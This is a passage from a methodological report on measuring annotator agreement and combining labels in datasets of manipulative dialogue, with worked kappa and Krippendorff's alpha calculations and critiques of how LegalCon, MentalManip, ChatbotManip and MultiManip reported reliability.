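A team of four, such as LegalCon's, can average Cohen's kappa over its six pairs of annotators, or calculate Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for the whole group. Artstein and Poesio prefer a group coefficient to an average of pairs. For a single-choice question with no missing answers, Fleiss' kappa and alpha are almost identical. Alpha is better if annotators skipped some dialogues, because Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of answers for every dialogue. Neither requires the same people to label every dialogue, so both suit MentalManip's changing groups of three.

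The six pairwise kappas are still worth publishing because they help diagnose disagreement. The average is 0.60 if every pair has a kappa of 0.60, but also if three annotators have a kappa of 0.80 with each other and 0.40 with the fourth. In the first case the team probably needs a better codebook, and in the second it needs to talk to the fourth annotator.

### Questions that follow a "yes"

Annotators answer a follow-up question, such as LegalCon's question about the primary manipulator, only if they said yes to the first question. A team can therefore compare two annotators' follow-up answers only on dialogues where both said yes. In the mixed set, Asha and Ben both said yes to 55 dialogues. Suppose they name the same manipulator in 44 of those (80%), and each chooses the five roles in the proportions 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Expected agreement is then 0.28 and kappa is 0.72, give or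 take 0.15. With the same rate of agreement on all 100 dialogues, the margin would be 0.11 (our calculations).

Comparing only the 55 dialogues in which both people saw manipulation reduces precision and probably favors the clearest cases. It leaves out the 15 dialogues they disputed, where it may be harder to say who is manipulating whom. If Asha labels the rest of the dataset alone, she will name a manipulator in every dialogue she marks yes, including some that Ben would have marked no. She named one in 63 of these 100 dialogues, and Ben named the same person in 44 of those 63, or 70%, compared with 80% of the 55 dialogues they both marked yes.

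One remedy is to treat "nobody" as a sixth possible answer and include all 100 dialogues. Asha and Ben then agree on 74 dialogues, choosing the same name in 44 and both answering "no" in 30, and kappa is 0.65 (our calculation). This kappa combines the yes-or-no question with the choice of name, so it should appear beside the 0.72, with the number of dialogues used for each.

A team with four annotators also needs a rule for dialogues that only two or three of them mark as manipulative. Sheshanarayana and colleagues say they filtered the items for LegalCon's follow-up questions, but they don't give the rule or the number of items left. Wang and colleagues report kappa only for MentalManip's opening question.

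### Verbal scales and comparisons between datasets

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | poor |
| up to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch offered their scale as a useful guideline but admitted that its boundaries were arbitrary. Other fields use different scales. Artstein and Poesio describe a convention from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, in which values above 0.8 are good and those between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Krippendorff, whose work is the source of that convention, later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".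 A kappa of 0.68 is therefore substantial on Landis and Koch's scale but just above the cutoff for tentative conclusions in content analysis. The interval for the mixed set, 0.53 to 0.83, covers three of Landis and Koch's categories.

The words are even less suitable for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. In the mostly-yes set, the same answers would count as slight agreement by kappa and almost perfect agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1.

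Ranking datasets by kappa also doesn't work when their shares of manipulative dialogues differ. Suppose every dialogue has a correct label and two annotators each find it 90% of the time, whichever label it is, with unrelated mistakes. We used Gwet's formulas to calculate how the annotators' scores depend on the dialogues they receive.

| Share of dialogues that are manipulative | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
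|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

The annotators are equally skilled in every row, but on Landis and Koch's scale their agreement is slight, substantial, moderate and fair. AC1 also varies, but less. A team that labelled randomly sampled ordinary conversation might get a very low kappa, even if the same annotators would have done well on film scenes chosen for signs of manipulation.

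LegalCon's agreement of 0.68 is higher than ChatbotManip's 0.61 and MentalManip's 0.596, but this doesn't show that LegalCon has the clearest codebook. The confidence interval around 0.68 probably includes the other two values, and the projects used different dialogues and different kinds of annotators. A fair comparison would have similar annotators apply each codebook to the same dialogues.

### Why agreement can't show that labels are right

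Agreement shows that labels are reliable, but not that they are correct, because two observers may share a prejudice, as Artstein and Poesio point out. If each dialogue has a correct label, then when Asha says yes and Ben says no, one of them must be wrong. Annotators split on 1,085 dialogues in MentalManip, so at least 1,085 of the 12,000 answers, or 9%, are wrong (our calculation). The counts don't give a useful upper limit on the error rate, because the unanimous labels could be wrong too.

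MentalManip's raw agreement and kappa are almost exactly those in the 70% row of the table, so they are consistent with each student being right 90% of the time. They are equally consistent with lower accuracy. Suppose each dialogue gives a strong first impression, the students report that impression 90% of the time, and it is wrong in one dialogue out of five. Raw agreement and kappa would be the same, but the students would be right only 74% of the time (our calculation).

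High agreement doesn't guarantee a good detector either. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which agreement coefficients were poor predictors of how well machine learning worked. Models could learn from very noisy labels if the errors were random, but did worse with more consistent labels if the disagreements followed a pattern. For example, if an annotator marks every raised voice as manipulation, a detector trained on those labels may learn to flag shouting.

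## Measuring agreement when a dialogue can carry several techniques

One annotator may mark both guilt-tripping and emotional appeal in a dialogue where another marks only emotional appeal. Whoever measures their agreement has to decide how much credit to give this partial match.

### Why kappa for exclusive categories fails

Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa assume that each annotator gives each dialogue exactly one label. A simple workaround is to treat every combination of techniques as a separate label. LegalCon's eleven techniques would then give 2,047 possible labels (our calculation), and the two annotators above would count as disagreeing completely. Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations*, warn that having so many categories lowers kappa.

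Another workaround is to count two annotators as agreeing if they mark at least one technique in common, but the more techniques they mark, the more likely they are to agree by chance. Two people choosing at random from eleven techniques would share at least one 9% of the time if each marked one, 35% if each marked two, and 66% if each marked three (our calculation).

Marchal and colleagues use simulation to correct for chance agreement. A program generates many random datasets that match the real data in how often each annotator uses each label and how often they give one label or two. The average agreement in these datasets becomes the expected agreement in the kappa formula. The researchers tested this and other methods on 884 sentences that people had written to continue a short text. Two experts had labelled how each sentence related to the text, choosing one or two of 19 categories.

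| What counts as agreement | Score after correction for chance |
|---|---|
| At least one shared label, ignoring how many labels each expert gave | 0.73 |
| At least one shared label, with simulated chance agreement | 0.68 |
| Overlap between all the labels, with simulated chance agreement | 0.50 |
| A match between one label drawn at random from each expert's answer | 0.38 |

The same answers scored from 0.38 to 0.73, depending on how agreement was measured. The lowest score comes from a method that treats a second label as a sign of doubt, so two experts who choose the same two labels get only half credit. The gap between 0.68 and 0.50 is more informative. The experts usually shared a label, but one gave two labels for 11% of the sentences and the other for 66%, although both had the same instructions. Annotators of manipulation may differ in the same way, so a team should publish the average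 number of techniques marked by each annotator.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the distance between two sets

Krippendorff's alpha can compare whole sets of labels. Its general form, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, sets out for any kind of observer or measuring instrument, is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two annotators' answers to the same dialogue. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two answers in the collection, whichever dialogues and annotators they came from. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when two answers to the same dialogue differ as much as two answers picked at random. If annotators mark many techniques, randomly picked answers overlap more, so expected disagreement falls. Alpha therefore accounts for how many techniques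 annotators mark without a separate simulation.

The formula leaves the choice of distance to the researcher. Three common choices for sets are:

- **Identical or not.** The distance is 0 if the two sets are the same and 1 if they differ at all.
- **Jaccard.** Divide the number of techniques that both annotators marked by the number that at least one of them marked, and subtract the result from 1.
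- **MASI.** Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, starts from the same fraction as Jaccard. She multiplies it by 2/3 if one set contains the other, or by 1/3 if the sets overlap but each has something the other lacks, and then subtracts from 1. Identical sets keep a distance of 0.

MASI therefore penalizes adding a technique less than replacing one with another. The table shows all three distances for an invented example with two annotators and four dialogues.

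| First annotator / second annotator | Identical or not | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| guilt-tripping and emotional appeal / emotional appeal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| framing / framing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| character attack / deflection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| guilt-tripping / guilt-tripping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Observed disagreement** | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| **Expected disagreement** | 0.929 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
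| **Alpha** | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Observed disagreement is the average of the four distances above it. For expected disagreement, we compare each of the eight sets with every other, which makes 28 pairs. Two pairs are identical (the two framing sets and the two guilt-tripping sets), and the set with two techniques partly overlaps with three others. In the Jaccard column, those three pairs have a distance of 0.5 and the remaining 23 have a distance of 1, so the total is 24.5 and the average is 0.875. Alpha is 1 − 0.375 / 0.875, or 0.57 (our calculation).

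### What LegalCon's 0.41 could mean

Alpha varies by 0.11 across the distance measures even though only one of the four dialogues has partly overlapping sets. The range widens when annotators mark more techniques. Suppose two annotators each mark three of LegalCon's eleven techniques in every dialogue and always share exactly two, with every combination equally common. Alpha is about 0 if only identical sets count as agreement, 0.11 with MASI and 0.39 with Jaccard (our calculation).

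Sheshanarayana and colleagues report an alpha of 0.41 for techniques without saying which distance they used. If they used Jaccard, the figure could come from annotators who typically agreed on two techniques out of three. If they counted only identical sets as agreement, two annotators chose exactly the same set at least 41% of the time, which would be impressive with so many possible combinations. Jaccard is a reasonable guess because they used Jaccard similarity elsewhere in the paper to score their detection models, but nobody can fully interpret the 0.41 without knowing the distance.

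Whichever distance is used, an alpha of 0.41 means that the annotators' answers to the same dialogue differed 59% as much as answers picked at random.

### Krippendorff's thresholds and the word "moderate"

LegalCon's agreement score of 0.41 is far below Krippendorff's usual minimum of 0.80, and even his minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. His table of recommended sample sizes, reproduced in the ATLAS.ti manual's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, also covers a stricter minimum of 0.90.

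Sheshanarayana and colleagues call the agreement of 0.41 "moderate", which is the bottom of that range on Landis and Koch's scale. Menzner and Leidner consider universal cutoffs for such verbal labels particularly unsuitable for multi-label data, because the lowest possible score depends on the number of annotators and how common each label is.

People often reply that subjective tasks can't be held to Krippendorff's thresholds, and Sheshanarayana and colleagues come close to saying so. There is some evidence for this. In *Move by Move*, a study of how language models conduct psychotherapy (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), five licensed psychologists labelled 868 therapist turns from 19 transcripts of human sessions. They assigned each turn one or more of ten "moves", such as asking a question or challenging a belief. Each psychologist had more than six years of independent practice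 and received definitions, examples and rules for telling similar moves apart. Alpha with Jaccard distance ranged from 0.593 to 0.658 over the ten pairs of psychologists and averaged 0.627, just short of Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667.

But that result doesn't make LegalCon's alpha of 0.41 acceptable. If LegalCon also used Jaccard, the psychologists agreed much better than its annotators did, even though the psychologists were new to their scheme and LegalCon's annotators had written their own. The comparison is imperfect, because labelling one turn is easier than labelling a 1,000-word exchange, and naming a therapist's move is less contentious than accusing someone of manipulation. Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hateful posts is stronger evidence against the reply, because detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement on a task that had seemed thoroughly subjective. LegalCon's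 annotators worked from short definitions, so their low alpha doesn't show how well people could agree if they had better ones.

Marchal and colleagues describe a case where low agreement is misleading. Two annotators may both see the same two meanings in a text but be able to record only one. If each picks at random, they agree only half the time. LegalCon's annotators could mark every technique they saw, so a limit of one label can't explain their disagreement.

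The reply also mistakes the purpose of a threshold, which is to check whether the labels are reliable enough to use. Difficulty may explain a low alpha, but it doesn't make the labels more reliable. A researcher counting how often lawyers use deflection in LegalCon has equally uncertain labels whether the annotators were careless or the question was hard. If people legitimately differ about deflection, the dataset should keep their different answers, and the researcher should study them.

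### Agreement on each technique

A single alpha for all techniques can hide very uneven agreement. When we calculate alpha separately for each technique in the worked example, it is 1 for emotional appeal and framing, 0.53 for guilt-tripping, and 0 for character attack and deflection. Four dialogues are far too few to judge any technique, but a team with these results on a larger sample would know where to revise its codebook. The team should also tabulate what one annotator marked when another marked character attack. If the first annotator usually marked deflection, the two definitions probably overlap.

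To calculate alpha for one technique, a team treats it as a yes-or-no question and ignores the others. For overall alpha, Menzner and Leidner use Hamming distance, which is the share of all available techniques on which two annotators differ. They show that overall alpha is then almost exactly a weighted average of the alphas for each technique. A technique that appears in half of the answers gets the most weight, and one that appears in very few gets almost none. In their example, three people label four news sentences with up to 31 kinds of bias. Overall alpha is 0.23, but the alphas for individual kinds range from −0.13 to 1.

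Common labels also affect overall agreement in the psychotherapy study. Asking questions and reflecting back what the client said make up about 82% of the moves in Baldo and colleagues' table (our calculation), and they have the two highest alphas, 0.710 and 0.652. Alpha was only 0.335 for challenging a client's assumptions and 0.185 for supporting change, which includes strengthening hope and readiness. An overall figure above 0.6 is therefore a poor guide to agreement on those two moves.

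Baldo and colleagues point out that an uneven mix of labels can lower alpha, but rarity isn't the whole explanation. Psychoeducation, or explaining relevant information to the client, was rarer than supporting change but had an alpha of 0.584. Annotators can usually recognise an explanation from its wording, but they have to judge a remark's purpose to decide whether it strengthens hope.

Contro and colleagues published both alpha and Gwet's AC1 for each of ChatbotManip's questions, based on the 100 conversations in their agreement check.

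| Question | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in general | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Negging | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| All questions together | 0.49 | 0.56 |

No row reaches an alpha of 0.667. Peer pressure comes closest among the tactics, perhaps because a chatbot using it has to mention what other people do or think. To recognize negging, an annotator has to decide whether a remark is meant to make the user feel inadequate. If the alphas come from yes-or-no answers, those for peer pressure and negging each have a margin of error of roughly ±0.17 (our calculation). The gap between the two tactics is therefore probably real, but many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

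The choice of coefficient changes which tactics look unreliable. Contro and colleagues describe agreement on the tactics as moderate except for guilt-tripping and gaslighting, the two with the lowest AC1. By alpha, gaslighting ranks third of the seven tactics and negging ranks last. Emotional blackmail and guilt-tripping have almost the same alpha, but their AC1 values are 0.40 apart. If the figures for both tactics come from yes-or-no answers, we calculate that annotators agreed about emotional blackmail 82% of the time and about guilt-tripping 65% of the time. Emotional blackmail was much rarer, so more of its raw agreement could have come from everyone saying no. We can't do the same calculation for gaslighting, because its alpha and AC1 can't both come from the same yes-or-no answers.

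Agreement on gaslighting was weak, even though annotators usually recognized it in conversations where the prompt had requested it. These results are compatible because people who mark a tactic freely will find it in most of the conversations that contain it, but may still disagree about the other conversations.

The overall alpha of 0.49 is hard to interpret because Contro and colleagues don't explain how they combined the questions. The plain average for the seven tactics is 0.33 (our calculation). Contro and colleagues may have pooled every answer into one calculation, which would raise alpha. Annotators would then get credit for all knowing that chatbots are manipulative more often than they use emotional blackmail, even if the annotators couldn't agree on which conversations contained emotional blackmail.

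### MultiManip's kappa over twelve labels

Khanna and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.429 for MultiManip and called it moderate. Each of their five student annotators could assign a conversation one or more of 12 labels: the eleven techniques and "non-manipulative". They printed the standard formula, which is for annotators who each assign a single label. For each label, it counts the pairs of annotators who both chose it, then adds these counts together and divides by the number of pairs.

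Five annotators form ten pairs. If all five mark both shaming and anger, the formula counts ten agreeing pairs for each technique and divides the total of 20 by ten, so agreement on that conversation is 2, although the maximum should be 1. If all five mark shaming and each adds a different second technique, agreement is 1, the score that identical answers should get (our calculations). Extra labels also raise the agreement expected by chance, but there is no reason for the two effects to cancel out.

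The 0.429 agreement score also combines agreement on whether a conversation is manipulative with agreement on which techniques it uses. Annotators may agree that a conversation is harmless without being able to tell evasion from denial. About half of the conversations in MultiManip are non-manipulative, so high agreement on those could hide poor agreement on techniques.

Other figures in the paper suggest that agreement was weaker than 0.429 implies. Khanna and colleagues give an average agreement score for each label without defining it. The score appears to be the number of annotators, out of five, who chose the conversation's final label. It averages 3.02 for non-manipulative conversations and, by our calculation, about 2.2 for the techniques, so fewer than half of the annotators typically chose the technique that became the final label. If everyone had given only one label, we calculate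 that scores like these would produce a kappa of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Either the extra labels inflated the published kappa or the score measures something else.

Khanna and colleagues could resolve this with the answers they already have. Fleiss' kappa suits the yes-or-no question, and calculating alpha for each technique would show which ones their students could tell apart.

### What to compute and report

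The distance should match the way annotators worked. Menzner and Leidner compare one kind of task to an aircraft inspection, where an engineer checks for every possible defect and an unticked box means that defect is absent. ChatbotManip's annotators worked this way, rating each tactic in turn. Hamming distance suits their labels because it counts shared absences as agreement. LegalCon asked annotators which techniques the manipulator used, and they may not have considered all eleven each time. Jaccard or MASI is safer there because both ignore techniques that nobody marked. As with the coefficient, a team should choose the distance in advance, name it beside every alpha, and report alpha with a second distance for comparison.

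If some techniques are closely related, a team can also define its own distance. For example, confusing evasion with deflection could count as a smaller disagreement than confusing evasion with gaslighting. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* calculates alpha, and its documentation gives the formula in terms of a distance function.

Researchers should report alpha for each technique with the number of dialogues and how often annotators marked that technique. Krippendorff requires a sample large enough to expect five chance agreements per label, a rule ATLAS.ti repeats, so rare techniques need large samples. Two annotators would each have to mark a technique in at least 28% of the roughly 62 dialogues in LegalCon's check of techniques to reach five. A technique that appears in 10% of manipulative dialogues would need a sample of 500, three-quarters of all the manipulative dialogues in LegalCon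 (our calculations). A team that can't label that many should say its sample is too small to judge agreement on the technique, or merge the technique with a similar one and measure agreement on the merged label.

Each alpha also needs a confidence interval. Bootstrapping works as it does for kappa, as long as each random draw keeps all the annotators' answers to a dialogue together and the program recalculates expected disagreement every time. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting alphas. Resampling individual technique labels would make the interval misleading, because an annotator's choices within one dialogue are related. If many dialogues come from the same hearing, the team should resample whole hearings. As a rough example, if two annotators label 62 dialogues and the Jaccard distances between their answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, an alpha of 0.41 would have a margin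 of about ±0.12 (our calculation).

The last choice is how to treat dialogues for which an annotator marked no technique. Jaccard distance is undefined for two empty sets, because it would mean dividing zero by zero. A team can record "none" as a label, but then agreement about harmless dialogues raises alpha for techniques. Adding four dialogues that both annotators consider harmless to the worked example raises Jaccard alpha from 0.57 to 0.75, even though the annotators agree no better about techniques (our calculation). It is clearer to report alpha only for dialogues that both annotators marked as manipulative, and to report agreement across all dialogues on whether they are manipulative. The team should also state how many dialogues it excluded because only one annotator saw manipulation.

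A blank answer may also mean that someone skipped the question. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a project in which three people labelled texts with any of eight emotions, and one of them left many texts blank. On the 184 texts this person labelled, agreement with the other two was about 0.38 to 0.40 in macro F1, much higher than on the full dataset. The other two agreed with each other at about 0.49. The researchers therefore treated the blanks as missing answers. This was probably right for most of the blanks, but it also discarded any text in which the annotator looked for an emotion and found none.

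Annotators should therefore have an explicit option for when no listed technique applies. Baldo and colleagues gave their psychologists a separate label for turns that contained none of the defined moves, which they could not combine with any other label. A manipulation codebook needs one option for "not manipulative" and another for "manipulative, but none of these techniques", so that a blank means only that the annotator hasn't answered.

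## Combining the annotators' labels and removing disputed dialogues

Most detectors are trained on one answer per dialogue, but annotators often disagree, so a team needs a rule for combining the annotators' answers into a reference label. The table shows what six rules do when four annotators answer a yes-or-no question.

| Rule | Three yes, one no | Two yes, two no |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | yes | no label |
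| Plurality | yes | tie between yes and no |
| Unanimity | dropped | dropped |
| Adjudication | yes, or a judge decides | a judge decides |
| Weighting by reliability | usually yes | the more reliable pair wins |
| Soft label | 75% yes | 50% yes |

A majority label needs more than half of the votes, while a plurality label only needs more votes than any other. The two rules give the same result on a yes-or-no question, but with eleven techniques to choose from, a technique can win a plurality with two votes out of five.

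### Four annotators who are each right 80% of the time

Suppose every dialogue has a correct label, four annotators each choose it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All four are right on 0.8⁴, or 41%, of dialogues. Exactly three are right on 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2, which is also 41%, so the majority is correct on 82%. The annotators split two against two on 6 × 0.8² × 0.2², or 15%, and the majority is wrong on the other 3%. If the team drops the ties, 97% of the labels it keeps are correct. The table compares this with other ways of handling disputed dialogues (our calculations).

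| What the team does | Dialogues kept | Correct labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Drops ties | 85% | 97% |
| Settles ties by tossing a coin | 100% | 90% |
| Asks a fifth annotator about ties | 100% | 94% |
| Keeps only unanimous dialogues | 41% | 99.6% |

Three annotators would also produce 90% correct labels, so adding a fourth and breaking ties with a coin toss doesn't improve accuracy. The fourth annotator is useful because ties show which dialogues need another look. Having a fifth annotator read only the tied dialogues gives the same labels as having all five read everything, because a fifth vote can't overturn a three-to-one majority. The fifth annotator then reads 15% of the dialogues.

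Requiring all annotators to agree produces the cleanest labels, but it discards 59% of the collection and leaves only the dialogues that people find easy to label.

### Shared mistakes and dialogues with no single right answer

Annotators who have the same training, or see the same hints, tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose something misleads all four annotators in 10% of dialogues, such as shouting that they all take for manipulation. In the other 90%, each is right 89% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but the results change (our calculations):

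| | Unrelated mistakes | Some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement between two annotators | 68% | 82% |
| Tied dialogues | 15% | 5% |
| Correct labels after dropping ties | 97% | 89% |

The team with shared mistakes has wrong labels more than three times as often, but it would look better in a published paper because it has higher agreement and fewer dialogues to drop. Dropping ties doesn't remove the dialogues that misled everyone, because nobody disagreed about them.

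The calculation also assumes that each dialogue has a correct label. Suppose instead that 60% of careful readers would call a dialogue manipulative. If a team picks four of these readers at random, there is a 48% chance that most will say yes, an 18% chance that most will say no, and a 35% chance of a tie. If 95% of readers would call the dialogue manipulative, the chance of a tie is only about 1% (our calculations). A filter like the one Sheshanarayana and colleagues tried to apply to LegalCon therefore removes mostly contested dialogues, and the labels of the contested dialogues it keeps depend on which readers the team picked.

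### Weighted votes and soft labels

Counting every annotator's vote equally wastes information when one annotator is much more accurate than the others. Dawid and Skene (1979) devised a way to estimate the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together, without knowing either in advance. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites it as an early alternative to majority voting.

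The method starts from provisional labels, such as the majority label for each dialogue. A program uses them to estimate how often each annotator labels a dialogue manipulative, separately for manipulative and harmless dialogues. It then recalculates the probability that each dialogue is manipulative, giving more weight to annotators with low estimated error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

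For example, suppose half of all dialogues are manipulative, Asha is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carla are each right 65% of the time. If Asha labels a dialogue manipulative and the other two disagree, the odds that it is manipulative are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.35 / 0.65)², or 2.6 to 1. That is a probability of 72% (our calculation), so Asha's label outweighs the other two combined.

The program has no outside check on who is reliable. It gives annotators more weight mainly for agreeing with the emerging consensus, so someone who notices a tactic that the others miss will appear careless. If three annotators follow the same misleading suggestion from a language model, the program will give the least weight to the fourth, who ignored it. The method would therefore be risky for LegalCon, whose annotators drew on evidence from language models. Davani and colleagues object to later Bayesian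 methods of this kind because these still produce a single answer and so hide how much people disagreed.

A soft label keeps the disagreement by recording the share of annotators who gave each answer. In the example above, the soft label is 33% yes, because one of the three annotators said yes. The 72% is instead the probability that the single correct answer is yes. It has no clear meaning if Ben and Carla have a different idea of manipulation from Asha's, although the 33% would still describe how the team answered.

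Soft labels from small teams are very imprecise. If 60% of readers would call a dialogue manipulative, three annotators will still agree unanimously 28% of the time, giving it a soft label of 0% or 100%. Estimating the share of readers who would call a dialogue manipulative to within ten percentage points would take nearly 100 annotators per dialogue (our calculations). Three labels per dialogue, as in MentalManip, aren't enough to distinguish a dialogue that divides readers from one that an annotator mislabeled by accident.

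### How filtering changes a model's score

MentalManip comes in two versions, which can be compared to test the effect of removing disputed dialogues. One contains all 4,000 dialogues with their majority labels. The other leaves out the 27% on which the three students disagreed, keeping 2,915. Wang and colleagues tested the same models on both versions, and the table gives the share of test dialogues that each model labelled correctly.

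| Model | Unanimous version | Majority version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 0.657 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 0.724 | 0.672 |
| Llama-2-13B, no examples | 0.696 | 0.721 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on that version | 0.768 | 0.748 |

Wang and colleagues expected the majority version to be harder, and GPT-4 Turbo's results fit that. But the researchers split each version at random into training and test dialogues, so the two test sets contain different dialogues. The unanimous test set has 583, and the majority one should have about 800. If we treat the two as separate samples, the gap of 0.025 without examples has a margin of error of about ±0.05, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap of 0.052 with examples has a similar margin and only just exceeds it (our calculations).

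The share of manipulative dialogues also differs, at about 68% in the unanimous test set and 72% in the majority one. This explains why Llama-2-13B without examples, which labelled nearly every dialogue manipulative, scored higher on the supposedly harder majority set. On the unanimous set, GPT-4 Turbo with examples beat a program that labels every dialogue manipulative (0.724 against 0.68), but it lost to that program on the majority set (0.672 against 0.72). Publishing only the unanimous results would have made GPT-4 Turbo look better.

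If GPT-4 Turbo did equally well on unanimous dialogues in both test sets, we estimate that it matched the majority label on about 56% of the disputed dialogues without examples and 53% with them. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Reporting separate scores for the unanimous and disputed dialogues in a single test set would have measured the difference directly.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, reported results by level of agreement. Their dataset, UPHELD, concerns dialogue quality, not manipulation. Professional writers composed conversations, and language models proposed alternative next turns. Five people rated whether each proposal was reasonable and how well it matched the writer's own turn in content and style. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items. The researchers measured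 how well a language model acting as judge matched the winning human rating.

| People who gave the winning rating | Judge using a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of how difficult an item is. That is probably true, but scores on disputed items are also low because few people chose the winning rating. When only two out of five chose it, most people would fail to match it too. The corresponding scores for people are 0.47, 0.69 and 1.00, so the judge using a scale trails them by 0.13 on the most disputed items and by 0.37 on the unanimous ones. Its low score on disputed items is therefore due more to the lack of agreement on the winning rating than to the judge's own errors.

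### Training on disputed items and testing on them

Filtering the training data and filtering the test data have different effects. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) separated these effects in an experiment on offensive language. Five crowd workers labelled each of 10,753 tweets. The researchers built training sets of 900 tweets for each level of agreement (5–0, 4–1 and 3–2). Each set had equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive tweets, which avoids the unequal mixes that affect MentalManip. The table gives F1 scores for two of the training sets.

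| Votes on the test tweets | Trained on unanimous tweets | Trained on three-to-two tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.847 | 0.662 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.763 | 0.639 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.552 | 0.567 |

Training on unanimous tweets worked much better than training on three-to-two tweets, except for predicting three-to-two test tweets, where neither set helped much. Across all the test tweets, training on the 900 unanimous ones gave a score of 0.746, almost the same as training on all 2,700 (0.745). The researchers could therefore have labelled fewer tweets without lowering the score, if they had known in advance which ones people would agree on.

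The three-to-two labels still contained some information. When Leonardelli and colleagues replaced them with random labels, the trained model's score fell from 0.639 to 0.505, which is evidence against settling close votes by coin toss. The researchers also read the disputed tweets and found few signs of careless annotation. Many tweets lacked context, expressed anger at nobody in particular, or asked a rhetorical question. Courtroom dialogue also contains many rhetorical questions, and the missing context resembles the problem with Ruth's remark to her sister.

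Filtering the test data is harder to defend, because a test set made up mostly of easy cases inflates every system's score. Leonardelli and colleagues had new crowd workers label a sample of 1,173 tweets from OffensEval, a competition in which most systems had scored above 0.90. At least four of the five workers agreed on more than 90% of the sample. The 81 best submissions averaged 0.915 on unanimous tweets, 0.817 on four-to-one tweets and 0.656 on three-to-two tweets. The organizers may not have filtered the tweets, since easy cases may be common on Twitter anyway, but dropping disputed dialogues from a manipulation dataset deliberately creates the same imbalance.

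### Rules that change labels unnoticed

Khanna and colleagues write that they settled disagreements in MultiManip by majority rule. In their appendix, they define this as choosing whichever label or labels appeared most often, which is a plurality rule.

If the published agreement scores count the annotators who chose the final label, accusation and feigning innocence had on average only about 1.8 supporters out of five, so some final labels had only one. A label with one supporter can be among the most frequent only if no other label had two, so the five annotators must have named different techniques, and the rule would assign all of them to the conversation. This reading is somewhat uncertain because the published counts add up to 213 labels, while 220 conversations with at least one label each should have at least 220 (our calculation).

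The plurality rule can also label a conversation non-manipulative when most annotators found it manipulative. Suppose three annotators find a conversation manipulative but name evasion, denial and accusation respectively, while two find it harmless. "Non-manipulative" then wins with two votes against one for each technique. This may have happened in MultiManip, where the 105 non-manipulative conversations had an average support of 3.02. If each had at least three supporters, at most two of them could have had four or five (our calculation), which seems unlikely because annotators found these conversations comparatively easy. A safer procedure is to settle the yes-or-no question by majority first, then count votes for techniques.

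MentalManip has a different problem. Wang and colleagues assigned a technique to a dialogue if at least two of its three annotators had marked it. As a result, 664 of the 2,818 dialogues with a majority label of manipulative have no technique at all. The gaps are concentrated where annotators disagreed about manipulation (our calculations):

| Annotators who saw manipulation | Manipulative dialogues | Without a technique |
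|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 2,016 | 268 (13%) |
| 2 of 3 | 802 | 396 (49%) |

When only two annotators saw manipulation, only those two named techniques, so a technique needed both their votes. An empty list might mean that one annotator marked evasion and the other accusation, or that somebody chose "cannot decide", so it doesn't show that all eleven techniques were absent. Training a detector on these dialogues as examples with neither evasion nor accusation would give it a combination of labels that no annotator chose. Leaving them out of training for techniques, or using the individual votes, avoids this.

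ChatbotManip labels a conversation positive if its average rating is at least 4, which may be the neutral midpoint of the seven-point scale. This cut-off matters most for the roughly 450 conversations with a single annotator, because if 4 is neutral, one neutral answer is enough for a positive label. Contro and colleagues could check the effect by counting the averages of exactly 4 and repeating their analysis with those conversations labelled negative. The cut-off does little harm if few labels change, but if many do, some of the apparent manipulation is only annotators' indecision.

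### Disagreement as noise

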